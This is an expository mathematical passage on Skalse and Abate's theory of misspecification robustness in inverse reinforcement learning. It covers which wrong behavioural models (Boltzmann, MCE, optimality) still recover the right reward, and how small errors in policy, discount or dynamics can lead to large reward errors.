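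### Which conditions could we drop?

The core guarantee is the point of the definition, so it has to stay. The case for each of the others is different.

Skalse and Abate require that the assumed model be able to produce any behaviour the algorithm might see. An algorithm that assumes deterministic behaviour has no reward to return for an agent who randomises, so its output depends on how it was coded. Skalse and Abate exclude such data because they want results that hold for every algorithm with a given model. The condition also rules out cases where a model would count as robust only because the core guarantee never applies. For example, an agent might always take the first action, whatever they want. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action with positive probability, so no pair of rewards satisfies f(R₁) = g(R₂). Without the condition, the Boltzmann model would therefore count as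 robust to behaviour unrelated to what the agent wants.

Skalse and Abate point out that, in practice, most sensible algorithms would treat an action the agent never takes as having a low but positive probability. They think the condition could be dropped for such algorithms. But we would then have to replace it with a description of what the algorithm returns when no reward fits. If f can produce every policy, the condition holds automatically.

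**Adequacy.** This condition concerns how f performs when it is correct, which may seem odd because we assume it isn't. Skalse and Abate justify the condition with an abstract example of four rewards, which we can make concrete. The possible rewards are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), where little is at stake, and (20, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 20), where a lot is. According to f, people are Boltzmann-rational when little is at stake, but panic and choose uniformly at random when a lot is. The real agent, g, never panics and behaves the same under high stakes as under low ones.

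An algorithm that assumes f is correct returns (2, 1, 0) when the true reward is (2, 1, 0) or (20, 10, 0), and (0, 1, 2) in the other two cases, so it always gets the ordering right. Yet if f were correct, the algorithm would sometimes see uniformly random choices. These fit (20, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 20) equally well, so it could return the reverse of the true ordering.

Skalse and Abate regard the success in such cases as spurious, because g has to avoid exactly the blind spots of f. That is a judgement about what should count as robustness. The guarantee still holds, and someone who knew for certain that the agent never panics could rely on it. But a person who believes f has no reason to expect g to avoid those blind spots, and someone who knows g well enough to expect it could just assume g.

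For partitions, adequacy is an extra requirement only when f can produce some policy that g cannot. Suppose f and g produce the same set of policies, and f(R₁) = f(R₂). Then g(R₃) = f(R₁) for some R₃. By the core guarantee, R₁ and R₂ are both in the same class as R₃, so adequacy holds. In the example, g never produces the random policy, which is the one we cannot interpret using f.

The definition requires f ≠ g, meaning that the model is actually misspecified, only because it would be strange to call a model robust to misspecification with itself. Skalse and Abate say that dropping this requirement would change very little in the mathematics. P-robustness would then reduce to adequacy when f = g.

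Both definitions also assume that a model gives exactly one policy for each reward. This is true of Boltzmann rationality and MCE, but an agent who settles for anything "good enough" could follow many policies under the same reward. Skalse and Abate suggest assuming that such an agent has some fixed way of choosing, even if we don't know what it is. If G(R) is the set of policies the agent might follow, we can call f robust to G when f is robust to every function g that picks a policy from G(R) for each R. This standard is demanding because f must be robust to even the most inconvenient way of choosing. One could instead let a model return the whole set G(R), but then the algorithm would have to observe every policy in the set, and a single person follows only one.

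### The main tool for partitions

Skalse and Abate prove a result that gives every tolerable g at once, which avoids the slow process of checking the conditions for each g separately. Let t be a transformation, a function that turns each reward function into another, and write f∘t for the model that first applies t and then f. An agent that follows f∘t and has the reward R behaves as f predicts an agent with the reward t(R) would.

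*Suppose f is adequate for P. Then f is P-robust to misspecification with g if and only if f ≠ g and g = f∘t for some t that keeps every reward function in its own class of P.*

For the first half of the proof, suppose that f is P-robust to misspecification with g, and take any reward R. Because g produces no impossible data, there is a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). Let t(R) be one such R′, so g(R) = f(t(R)). The core guarantee then implies that t(R) is in the same class as R.

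For the second half, suppose that g = f∘t, that t keeps every reward in its class, and that f ≠ g. Every policy that g produces has the form f(t(R)), so f can produce it too. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), so R₁ and t(R₂) are in the same class because f is adequate. Since t(R₂) is also in the same class as R₂, so is R₁, which is the core guarantee.

We can therefore find everything that f tolerates by finding the reward transformations that preserve P and composing f with each of them. For ORD, these are the combinations of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. For OPT, they are the optimality-preserving transformations. The swap of two actions is f∘t, where t exchanges the first two rewards. This can change the ordering, so ORD rules it out. The agent with β = 2 is f∘t with t(R) = 2R. A transformation can also treat each reward differently. One that multiplies some rewards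 by 2 and others by 10 describes an agent who concentrates harder on some problems than on others, and the Boltzmann model tolerates this agent as well.

### Information, symmetry and slack

Several other results about partitions follow in a few lines each.

If f is P-robust to misspecification with g, then g is adequate for P. Suppose g(R₁) = g(R₂). Then some R₃ has f(R₃) equal to this policy, and by the core guarantee R₃ is in the same class as both R₁ and R₂, so R₁ and R₂ are in the same class. Therefore, if an algorithm that knows g exactly can't infer the class of the true reward from the agent's behaviour, an algorithm that assumes another model can't reliably infer it either. For example, an agent who always takes the best action behaves the same way under the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, −50, 1.9), so we can't learn how it ranks the other two actions, whichever f we choose.

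Robustness is symmetric when f and g produce the same set of policies. In that case, if f is P-robust to misspecification with g, then g is P-robust to misspecification with f, because the core guarantee is the same in both directions and g is adequate by the previous result. We can therefore group models into families in which each model is P-robust to misspecification with every other.

Robustness may not be symmetric when the two models can produce different sets of policies. Let f be Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, and let g describe an agent who rescales every nontrivial reward to the same size before choosing, and so acts about as decisively when the stakes are low as when they are high. Then f is ORD-robust to misspecification with g. But g is not ORD-robust to misspecification with f, because no reward would lead to a very decisive agent's policy under g.

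An adequate model f is not P-robust to any misspecification exactly when its ambiguity, Am(f), equals P. If Am(f) = P, replacing a reward with another in the same class of P never changes the policy, so f∘t always equals f. If Am(f) is finer than P, there are two rewards in the same class of P that f maps to different policies. We can define g to equal f except that it exchanges those two policies, and f is then P-robust to misspecification with g.

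f can tolerate errors because it makes more distinctions within a class than it needs to. For example, the Boltzmann model distinguishes (2, 1, 0) from (4, 2, 0), although they order policies identically, so a mistake about β does no damage. Less ambiguous models should therefore tolerate more errors, since the more finely f divides each class, the more distinct models f∘t there are. Skalse and Abate remark that their result suggests less ambiguous models are less robust, but this appears to be a slip, because it conflicts with the result.

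Finally, discarding data never restores robustness. Let h be any further processing of the data, such as recording only the agent's most frequent action in each state. If f is not P-robust to misspecification with g, and g produces no data that f rules out, then h∘f is not P-robust to misspecification with h∘g. If f(R₁) = g(R₂) for two rewards in different classes, then h(f(R₁)) = h(g(R₂)) too. Likewise, two rewards that violate adequacy for f also violate it for h∘f, and if f = g, then h∘f = h∘g. Any failure of robustness in a model of the agent's Q-function therefore carries over to every policy that we could compute from it.

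### Why distances are harder

Nearly all of these proofs use an intermediate reward, R₃. If R₁ is equivalent to R₃, and R₃ to R₂, then R₁ is equivalent to R₂. Closeness isn't transitive in this way, because if R₁ and R₂ are each within ε of R₃, they can be up to 2ε apart. Only the result about discarding data carries over to ε-robustness unchanged.

Three rewards are enough to show what goes wrong. Let a, b and c lie in a row, with a and b at distance ε, b and c at distance ε, and a and c at distance 2ε. (On the sphere where STARC distances live, the distance from a to c is slightly less than 2ε, about 0.199 when ε is 0.1. The examples still work, with 2ε replaced by this distance.)

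A misspecified model can give a better guarantee than the correct one. Suppose rewards a and c are each within ε of b but 2ε from each other. Let f map a, b and c to three different policies, and let g map all three to f(b). If the data come from g, an algorithm that assumes f is given f(b) and returns b, which is within ε of the true reward. Since f is adequate and can produce f(b), it is ε-robust to misspecification with g. An algorithm that correctly assumes g finds that all three rewards fit equally well, so it may return a when the true reward is c, an error of 2ε. Skalse and Abate call this "somewhat pathological".

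The wrong model happens to select the middle reward here, but it contains no extra information. An algorithm that assumes g could select that reward too if it had a rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well. Real algorithms have such a rule, called an inductive bias, which may, for example, favour simple rewards. Both definitions leave out this bias and require the guarantee to hold for every reward that fits.

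For partitions, Skalse and Abate prove that this strictness excludes no case in which some rule would work. Suppose some rule always leads to a reward in the right class, both when the agent follows f and when it follows g. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), the algorithm receives the same policy in both cases and returns the same reward, which must be equivalent to both R₁ and R₂. So R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, and the core guarantee holds whatever the rule is. The same argument also proves adequacy.

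When error is measured as a distance, the choice of rule can matter. Let δ be the largest distance between two rewards that f maps to the same policy, which Skalse and Abate call the upper diameter of Am(f). Even when f is correct, every rule has a worst-case error of at least δ/2. If f(R₁) = g(R₂) for two rewards at distance η, the error on R₂ is at least η − δ under any rule. A better rule can therefore reduce the error by at most δ, so the choice makes no difference when δ is 0.

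Symmetry fails too, even when f and g produce the same policies. The counterexample needs two more rewards, a′ very close to a and c′ very close to c. Let f map a and a′ to one policy, b to a second, and c and c′ to a third. Let g map a, b and c to f(b), and let it agree with f on a′ and c′. Both models produce the same three policies. If an algorithm assumes f but the data come from g, its error never exceeds ε. But g maps a and c, which are 2ε apart, to the same policy, so g is not adequate at ε and cannot be ε-robust to anything.

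The main tool also fails, because f can be adequate and t small without f being ε-robust to misspecification with f∘t. Suppose f maps a and b to the same policy and c to a different one. This f is adequate because a and b are only ε apart. Let t move c to b and leave a and b where they are, so that no reward moves by more than ε. When the true reward is c, an agent that follows f∘t produces the policy f(b), which equals f(a). The algorithm may then return a, which is 2ε from c.

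### What survives for distances

By the triangle inequality, the error bound at most doubles in each case. If f is ε-robust to misspecification with g, and g(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most 2ε apart. This is because some R₃ satisfies f(R₃) = g(R₁) = g(R₂), and the core guarantee puts R₃ within ε of both R₁ and R₂. The row of three rewards shows that 2ε is the best possible bound. The same bound gives a weaker form of symmetry, in which g is 2ε-robust to misspecification with f whenever f and g produce the same set of policies.

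The main tool is the following result. Suppose f is adequate at ε, t moves each reward by at most ε, and f∘t differs from f. Then f is 2ε-robust to misspecification with f∘t. To see why, suppose f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)). Then R₁ is within ε of t(R₂) because f is adequate at ε, and t(R₂) is within ε of R₂, so R₁ is within 2ε of R₂.

The converse holds with the same ε. If f is ε-robust to misspecification with g, then for each R we can again choose t(R) so that f(t(R)) = g(R), and the core guarantee gives d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε. Thus every such g has the form f∘t, with t satisfying this bound. This argument seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's statement that some such g do not have this form. Some models to which f is only 2ε-robust do not have it.

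The factor of two disappears when f maps two rewards to the same policy only if they are at distance 0. The first of the two steps in the proof then has length 0 and the total is at most ε. This gives an exact criterion, which Skalse and Abate proved in their 2024 paper:

*If f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies d(R₁, R₂) = 0, then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if and only if f ≠ g and g = f∘t for some t with d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε for every R.*

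Boltzmann rationality and MCE meet this requirement under the STARC distance, because rewards that they map to the same policy always have the same ordering. The optimality model does not meet it, because it maps the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, −50, 1.9) to the same behaviour even though they are 0.71 apart. So in the one-state environment it is not adequate, and hence not robust to anything, at any ε below 0.71.

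### Which definition to use

If d(R₁, R₂) = 0 exactly when R₁ and R₂ are in the same class of P, then 0-robustness and P-robustness require the same four conditions. ORD and the STARC distance match in this way. A model that is ε-robust to an error is also robust to it at every larger ε, so a model that is ORD-robust to an error is ε-robust to it under STARC for every ε.

OPT has no such natural partner. One can always define a distance that is 0 within a class and 1 between classes, but it carries no more information than the partition. A continuous distance cannot match OPT at all. The rewards (2, 1.9, 0), (2, 1.99, 0), (2, 1.999, 0) and so on all share an optimum with (2, 1, 0), so they would all be at distance 0 from it, and by continuity so would their limit (2, 2, 0), which has other optimal policies. A distance that matches OPT must therefore jump wherever the best actions tie. (STARC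 distances jump as well, but only at trivial rewards.)

Partitions are better for finding out which kinds of error leave a conclusion intact. They give exact criteria for any adequate model, sort models into families, and produce answers that are easy to interpret. Skalse and Abate keep using them for these reasons, though in their 2024 paper they call the earlier analysis "somewhat blunt".

The bluntness matters when the error is small. Suppose an agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, except that it overrates the second action by 1% of the difference between the best and worst rewards. The agent then treats (2, 1, 0) as (2, 1.02, 0), which has a different ordering, and (2, 1.99, 0) as (2, 2.01, 0), which has a different optimum. The ordinary Boltzmann model is therefore neither ORD-robust nor OPT-robust to this error. But it is ε-robust at ε = 0.006 by the exact criterion, since the transformation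 never moves a reward further than that.

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that an algorithm with almost the right discount γ and transition function τ would learn a reward that orders policies almost correctly. Testing this also requires a distance, because a partition doesn't show how large a mistake is.

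## Which wrong models of behaviour still give the right reward?

We saw that an adequate model f tolerates exactly those agents who behave as f predicts for some reward equivalent to their own. Skalse and Abate worked out what these agents look like for each standard model under OPT, ORD and the STARC distance. The table gives their results, where the angles are between canonicalised rewards.

| Assumed model | Optimal policies stay right (OPT) if | Whole ordering stays right (ORD) if | Error stays within ε < 0.5 (STARC) if |
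|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | the agent takes every action sometimes, and the optimal actions most often | only β is wrong | the agent acts like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward is at most 2 arcsin ε away from the true one |
| Maximal causal entropy (MCE) | the agent acts like an MCE agent whose reward has the same optimal policies | only α is wrong | the agent acts like an MCE agent whose reward is at most 2 arcsin ε away from the true one |
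| Optimality | never | never | never, if ε is below a threshold that depends on the environment |

### Boltzmann rationality

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes the best action in each state most often, so an algorithm that assumes this model treats the most frequent action as the best. The algorithm therefore finds the right optimal policies as long as the agent favours the optimal actions, however it behaves otherwise. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model is OPT-robust to misspecification with a behavioural model g if and only if g differs from it and, for every reward and in every state, gives each action positive probability and the optimal actions the highest probability. If several actions tie for best, g must give them equal probability.

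Many agents meet this condition. One takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Another considers only how the actions rank. The condition even allows an agent to rank the inferior actions backwards. Suppose the true reward is (2, 1, 0) and the agent takes the three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 takes the logarithms of these probabilities and learns a reward of about (1.79, 0, 1.10). The first action is still best, but if it becomes unavailable, a machine that maximises the learned reward will choose the worst action. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.56.

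The same theorem holds when the assumed model uses a formula other than the exponential one, as long as the model favours the optimal actions in this way and can produce every policy that gives all actions positive probability.

The learned reward ranks all policies correctly only if β is the only error in the model of behaviour. In the running example, an algorithm that assumes β = 1 learns (4, 2, 0) from an agent with β = 2, and this reward ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, (2, 1, 0). In general, the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by the agent's β and divided by the assumed β.

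The agent's β may differ from one reward function to another, but the assumed β has to be constant. Skalse and Abate's 2023 theorem wrongly lets the assumed β vary with the reward too. If it varies, the algorithm can end up assuming that everyone is equally decisive, and then it can't explain an unusually decisive person. Their 2024 version of the theorem corrects this error.

The agent's β must be the same in every state. Suppose a driver is on a busy road or a quiet road with equal probability at every step, whatever she does. On each road she chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. She concentrates harder on busy roads, so her β is 2 there and 1 on quiet roads. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 will infer that the better action is worth 2 on busy roads and 1 on quiet ones. It gets the optimal policy right, but it prefers a policy that always errs on quiet roads to one that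 always errs on busy roads, although the two are equally good.

Even an error in β alone can matter if someone combines the rewards of several people. Suppose Ann's reward for two options is (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 2), on a common scale. The second option has the higher total. If Ann has β = 3, Bob has β = 1, and the algorithm assumes β = 1 for both, it learns (3, 0) for Ann and (0, 2) for Bob, and the first option now has the higher total. The algorithm ranks the options correctly for each person, but it treats Ann's more consistent choices as evidence of a stronger preference.

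### Maximal causal entropy

For MCE, a wrong α only rescales the learned reward. If we multiply the reward by c, the agent maximises c times its return plus α times its entropy bonus, which leads to the same policy as the original reward with entropy weight α/c. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong α is the only error under which the ordering is always right. The agent's α, like β, may vary with the reward function.

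An algorithm can't in general assume Boltzmann rationality when MCE is true, or the reverse, and still infer the right reward. Although the two models look similar, an MCE agent sometimes takes a worse action more often than a better one. Suppose a person chooses between two cafés, each with two dishes. Café A has one dish worth 1 and one that makes her ill, worth −100. Café B has two dishes worth 0.8 each. Nothing after lunch depends on her choice, and γ = 0.9. Café A is better, since she can order the good dish. But an MCE agent gets a bonus for randomness, and at B she can pick a dish at random without loss. With α = 1, B's total value to her, including this bonus, is 0.8 + log 2 ≈ 1.49, against about 1 for A, so she goes to B 61% of the time. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that B is better.

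The condition for MCE to keep the optimal policies right is harder to describe. Skalse and Abate don't state it as a theorem because they found no intuitive way to put it, but we can make it more concrete. If an MCE algorithm observes the policy π, one reward that explains it is

R(s, a, s') = α log π(a | s).

Under the reward α log π(a | s), the soft value of every state is α log Σ_a π(a | s) = 0, so the soft Q-value of each action is α log π(a | s), which produces π. Every other reward that explains π differs from this one only by shaping and redistribution. The algorithm therefore treats a policy as optimal if it maximises the expected discounted sum of log π(a | s). In a deterministic environment, this roughly requires the most probable path to be the best one, whereas a Boltzmann algorithm requires the most probable action in each state to be the best one.

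In the café example, the path through A scores log 0.39 ≈ −0.94, because the choice of dish there is nearly certain and adds almost nothing. The path through B scores log 0.61 + 0.9 log 0.5 ≈ −1.12. An MCE algorithm therefore correctly ranks A above B.

The same calculation shows how an MCE algorithm can infer the wrong reward from a Boltzmann-rational agent. Suppose B's dishes are worth 1.2 each, so B is the better café. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 goes there 54% of the time and then chooses between the dishes at random. The path through B now scores −1.23 and the path through A scores −0.79, so the algorithm ranks A above B.

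In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate place the robustness of MCE between that of Boltzmann rationality and optimality. This ranking is hard to justify by counting tolerated errors, because Boltzmann rationality and MCE have the same ambiguity, and composing each with the same transformations gives two lists of tolerated agents that match one to one. But the Boltzmann condition is easier to state and check, which may make it more useful in practice.

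### Optimality

Suppose an algorithm assumes that the agent takes all optimal actions in each state and no others, and records only which actions it sees. If it observes the set {1, 2}, it returns a reward for which actions 1 and 2 are the optimal actions. This reward has the right optimal policies only if 1 and 2 are also the optimal actions under the true reward, in which case the agent has done exactly what the algorithm assumed. The algorithm is therefore always right only for an agent that fits the model perfectly, so the optimality model tolerates no misspecification. In the terms of the previous section, its ambiguity already equals OPT.

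If an agent breaks ties by always taking just one optimal action, its behaviour does not show which other actions are optimal. With one state and three actions, there are seven possible sets of optimal actions but only three possible behaviours, so some rewards with different optimal policies must produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that, among models in which agents take only optimal actions, only the model in which they take all of them is adequate for OPT. None of these models is adequate for ORD, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

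The assumption that the agent is exactly optimal is not robust to noise. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action at least occasionally, so given enough data, the algorithm will observe them all and infer that the agent is indifferent between them, whatever the true reward is. A practical algorithm would presumably discard rare actions as mistakes, but then it would no longer assume exact optimality.

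Skalse and Abate show that every sound and complete distance has a threshold for ε below which the optimality model is still not ε-robust to anything, except again with one state and two actions. They expect the threshold to be large but difficult to calculate in general. We can calculate it in the running example, where the canonicalised rewards lie in a plane and those for which the first action is uniquely best fill a wedge of 120 degrees. The threshold there is therefore sin 60°, or about 0.87. It is at least 0.95 with one state and ten actions, since two rewards can have the same best action but differ in nearly everything else.

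### Why a wrong scale is a natural error to tolerate

Boltzmann rationality and MCE are both robust to a wrong scale. Skalse and Abate argue that we should expect the same of many other models if they are continuous, meaning that a small change in the reward leads to only a small change in the policy.

Suppose a continuous model f is unaffected by the scale of the reward, so that f(cR) = f(R) for every reward R and every positive c. As c shrinks towards zero, cR approaches the zero reward, so by continuity f(cR) approaches f(0). Since f(cR) always equals f(R), it follows that f(R) = f(0). This holds for every R, so the model predicts the same behaviour for every reward. A continuous model whose predictions depend on the reward must therefore be affected by scale for at least some rewards.

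One could object that this argument depends entirely on what happens near zero, since an agent could rescale every nontrivial reward to the same size before acting and switch abruptly to random choice only when the reward is trivial. Skalse and Abate give a second argument, which they describe as rough, based on counting dimensions. In the running example, a policy has two free probabilities, so the policies that take every action with positive probability fill the inside of a triangle. The orderings of policies correspond to directions in a plane, which form a circle, plus a single point for indifference. If behaviour depends only on the ordering and changes continuously around the circle, the resulting policies form a loop inside the triangle and miss almost all of it. A model that distinguishes every ordering and can produce every policy inside the triangle must therefore depend on more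 than the ordering.

The misspecification must amount to a change in the reward that preserves the ordering of policies, and only three kinds of change do: shaping, redistribution and scaling. Redistribution leaves the expected value of every policy unchanged, so most models will ignore it. Most models with exponential discounting will ignore shaping too, which leaves scaling. If a model responds to scale and is adequate for ORD, it is robust to an agent who responds as though the reward had a different scale. Adequacy has to be shown separately, and a model that confuses different orderings isn't ORD-robust to any misspecification.

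### How much distortion fits within ε

For the Boltzmann and MCE models, the distance version allows an agent to act on a distorted reward t(R) as long as t(R) is always within ε of R. Skalse and Abate describe these distortions exactly for ε < 0.5. One may apply any combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling, then move the reward by at most

sin(2 arcsin ε) × (length of the canonicalised reward),

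and then apply any such combination again.

The formula comes from geometry. We saw that the STARC distance equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the canonicalised rewards, so a distance of ε means an angle of 2 arcsin ε. If we picture the canonicalised reward as an arrow of length L, we have to move its tip by at least L sin θ to turn it through an angle θ of less than 90 degrees. For small ε, the permitted move is therefore about 2εL.

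Skalse and Abate first published this formula with ε/2 in place of ε because their proof omits the factor of one half in their definition of distance. They also describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their definition it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle corresponds to a distance of 0.71.

The next table converts ε into angles. For the one-state environment with three actions, the last column gives the most true reward that a machine could lose by fully optimising the learned reward, as a share of the achievable range.

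| ε | Largest angle | Permitted move, as a share of length | Largest loss after full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.7° | 10% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 11.5° | 20% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 23.1° | 39% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 34.9° | 57% | 57% |

At ε = 0.1, the agent may treat (2, 1, 0) as (2, 1.35, 0), which does no harm under full optimisation. It may also treat (2, 1.6, 0) as a reward that makes the second action slightly better than the first. The agent then takes the second action and loses 0.4, a fifth of the range of 2, even though an ε of 0.1 sounds strict.

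The distance version is less strict about the driver who concentrates harder on busy roads. Her behaviour distorts the ordering, but the algorithm's error never exceeds 0.17, whatever the rewards on the two roads. If her β were ten times higher on busy roads, the bound would be 0.46.

### Do human biases fit?

Skalse and Abate leave hyperbolic discounting and prospect theory, a descriptive account of how people choose under risk, to future work. But the condition for Boltzmann rationality can be used to check any bias quickly. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality still learns the right optimal policies if the bias never makes a worse action the most frequent one, and the person takes every action sometimes and tied actions equally often.

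Inattention passes this test if it only makes choices more random, but several well-known biases fail it. For the gym member from earlier, exercising gives a reward of −16 immediately and 30 one step later. With an exponential discount of γ = 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11, so it is better than going home. But she discounts hyperbolically and values it at −1, so with β = 1 she exercises only 27% of the time. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality with γ = 0.9 therefore infers that she is better off at home.

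Risk aversion fails as well. A risk-averse person might prefer a sure 45 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, though the gamble is worth 50 on average. If the only other option is worth nothing, a machine that copies this preference loses 5 out of a range of 50, which may be acceptable. But ε-robustness requires the error to be small for every reward, and the same person might prefer a sure 1,000 to a 1% chance of a million. That gamble is worth 10,000 on average, so if the only other option is again worth nothing, the loss is 90% of the range.

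Someone can also have good reasons to choose a worse action most often. The traveller from earlier avoids connections because she knows she sometimes makes mistakes, which is a good choice given her limitations. But an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that she likes direct trains for their own sake.

A bias that scales with the strength of the person's preferences can stay within a small ε, because the permitted move is a share of the canonicalised reward's length. A habit of fixed strength can't, because it exceeds the permitted move when preferences are weak enough. Suppose someone doesn't care which of three dishes she gets, but tends to order the first one on the menu. Her true reward is trivial, so the permitted move is zero, but the algorithm infers a preference for the first dish, at a distance of 0.5 from the truth. If she slightly dislikes the first dish, the habit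 can outweigh the dislike and completely reverse the learned reward. Making the habit weaker doesn't restore the guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold for every reward, including those that express an even weaker preference.

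## Why can a tiny error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

The habit of ordering the first dish is one case of a general problem. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a small error in the reward when the agent's policy differs slightly from the predicted one. None of the standard models can guarantee it when the assumed discount γ or transition function τ is slightly wrong. But the proofs rely on unusual reward functions, so we need to see how they work before judging how much the results matter.

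### A slightly different policy

Suppose an algorithm assumes the model f, and the agent's policy is always within a distance δ of the policy that f predicts. Skalse and Abate call the agent's behaviour a δ-perturbation of f. They call f ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to misspecification with every δ-perturbation that yields only policies f can produce. This covers every bias that has only a small effect on behaviour. Sampling error has a similar effect, since a policy estimated from limited data is also slightly inaccurate.

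They prove an exact criterion:

*f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if and only if any two rewards more than ε apart lead, under f, to policies more than δ apart.*

Suppose first that distant rewards lead to distant policies, and that the algorithm returns R₁ when the true reward is R₂. Then the agent's policy is f(R₁), which is within δ of f(R₂), so R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. Conversely, suppose two rewards are more than ε apart but f maps them to policies within δ of each other. An agent that swaps these two policies and otherwise follows f is a δ-perturbation of f, so the algorithm confuses the two rewards.

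Boltzmann rationality fails this test. In the one-state environment with three actions and β = 1, the reward (0.01, 0, −0.01) leads to the policy (0.3367, 0.3333, 0.3300), and the negated reward leads to the same probabilities in reverse order. The Euclidean distance between the two policies is only about 0.009, but the STARC distance between the rewards is 1, the maximum.

Every continuous model fails in the same way. For any nontrivial reward R, the opposite rewards ηR and −ηR both approach zero as η shrinks, so a continuous model maps them to increasingly close policies. However small δ is, some pair of opposite rewards therefore has policies within δ of each other, and no guarantee below ε = 1 is possible. The optimality model isn't continuous, but as we saw, it isn't robust to anything when ε is below its threshold.

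A person's behaviour doesn't reveal how much she cares about what happens. The person in this example hardly cares, so a reversed reward would make her only 0.02 per step worse off. But someone with the reward (1, 0, −1) and β = 0.01 follows exactly the same policy, because her choices are extremely noisy. More data would help only if the model were correct. In that case, after about 60,000 choices, the difference between how often she takes the first and third actions would be about two standard errors.

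Requiring reward functions to have some minimum length doesn't help. The rewards (1.01, 1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1, 1.01) have the same length, about 1.73, but rank the actions in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's proof uses this trick, adding a large shaping term to a tiny preference.

Very large rewards also cause a milder problem. Under the rewards (20, 10, 0) and (20, 0, 10), a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the first action more than 99.99% of the time. The two policies are less than 0.0001 apart, but the STARC distance between the rewards is 0.5. Confusing the two rewards does no harm under full optimisation, because the first action is optimal under both.

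### A slightly wrong discount

The three standard models are all invariant to potential shaping, meaning that adding a shaping term at the agent's discount doesn't change the policy. Skalse and Abate prove that no model with this property is ε-robust to any error in the discount, for any ε below 0.5. This requires only that actions sometimes affect where the agent goes next. Otherwise, the agent never has to choose between an earlier reward and a later one.

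A guarantee that the learned reward is within 0.5 of the true reward is very weak, because an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the zero reward would also meet it.

To see why the discount matters so much, consider the shaping term

1000 (0.9 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)),

where Φ is 1 at one absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and 0 everywhere else. Entering the state earns 1000 × 0.9 = 900, and every later step there costs 100. At a discount of γ, entering is therefore worth

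900 − 100γ / (1 − γ).

This comes to 0 at γ = 0.90 and about −111 at γ = 0.91. The term works like a loan. At γ = 0.90 the repayments exactly cancel the money received, so the loan has no effect on behaviour, but at γ = 0.91 the repayments outweigh the money received.

Suppose a person chooses once between this absorbing state and another one. Entering the first earns her 1, and nothing else earns anything. If we add the loan to her reward, her behaviour at γ = 0.90 stays the same, and no algorithm can tell the two rewards apart. At γ = 0.91, entering the first state is worth 1 under the original reward and about −110 with the loan added. The two rewards then rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1.

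A smaller error in the discount can still cause the problem, but only with a larger loan. In this example, the multiplier could be reduced from 1000 to about 9 and still reverse the preference at γ = 0.91, but at γ = 0.901 it would have to be at least about 99. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it applies however small the error is.

Shaping terms have the same form as ordinary investments, so they are more than a mathematical trick. If someone pays 9 for a machine that yields 1 at every later step, the purchase is worth 0 at γ = 0.90 and about 1.1 at γ = 0.91. We also can't expect to know a person's discount precisely, since published estimates of human discount rates cover a fairly wide range, as Skalse and Abate point out.

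Assuming hyperbolic discounting instead wouldn't necessarily help. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for it, but we can construct a similar failure. Suppose someone weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), and a decision commits her to losing 250 now and gaining 1000 three steps later. If k = 1, this trade-off is worth −250 + 1000/4 = 0, so adding it to her reward leaves her choice unchanged. If k = 1.05, it is worth about −9, enough to reverse any preference weaker than that. A small error in k can therefore be as harmful as a small error in γ, at least in this environment. Skalse and Abate's separate paper on non-exponential discounting, the source of the gym example, concludes more broadly that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the right optimal policy.

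### Slightly wrong dynamics

An error in the transition function τ causes the same kind of failure, but through S'-redistribution instead of shaping. If a model is invariant to S'-redistribution, it is not ε-robust to any error in τ for any ε below 0.5, even if τ is wrong for only one action in one state.

Here the hidden term works like a bet. Suppose an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.5, and the reward is 1000 in the first and −1000 in the second. The bet is worth nothing on average, so it has no effect on the agent's behaviour. If the probability of the first state is 0.51, the bet is worth 20 each time the agent takes the action, which can outweigh everything else in the reward.

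Skalse and Abate give a less artificial example. An agent moves on a grid that wraps around at the edges, and the ground is slippery. When the agent tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left, so they lead to the same behaviour. On firm ground, where the agent always moves straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

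These failures also appear when we measure closeness with partitions. The standard models are not even OPT-robust to an error in γ or τ, except that an error in γ does no harm when actions don't affect where the agent goes. The failure for τ extends to every policy we could compute from the optimal Q-function, Q*, because Q* is already invariant to redistribution, and discarding information by computing a policy from it can't restore robustness.

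### Is the mismatch to blame?

The discount theorem involves three discounts: the one the algorithm assumes, the one the agent has, and the one we use to measure the distance between rewards. The theorem holds for any choice of the third, but the reason for the failure depends on that choice.

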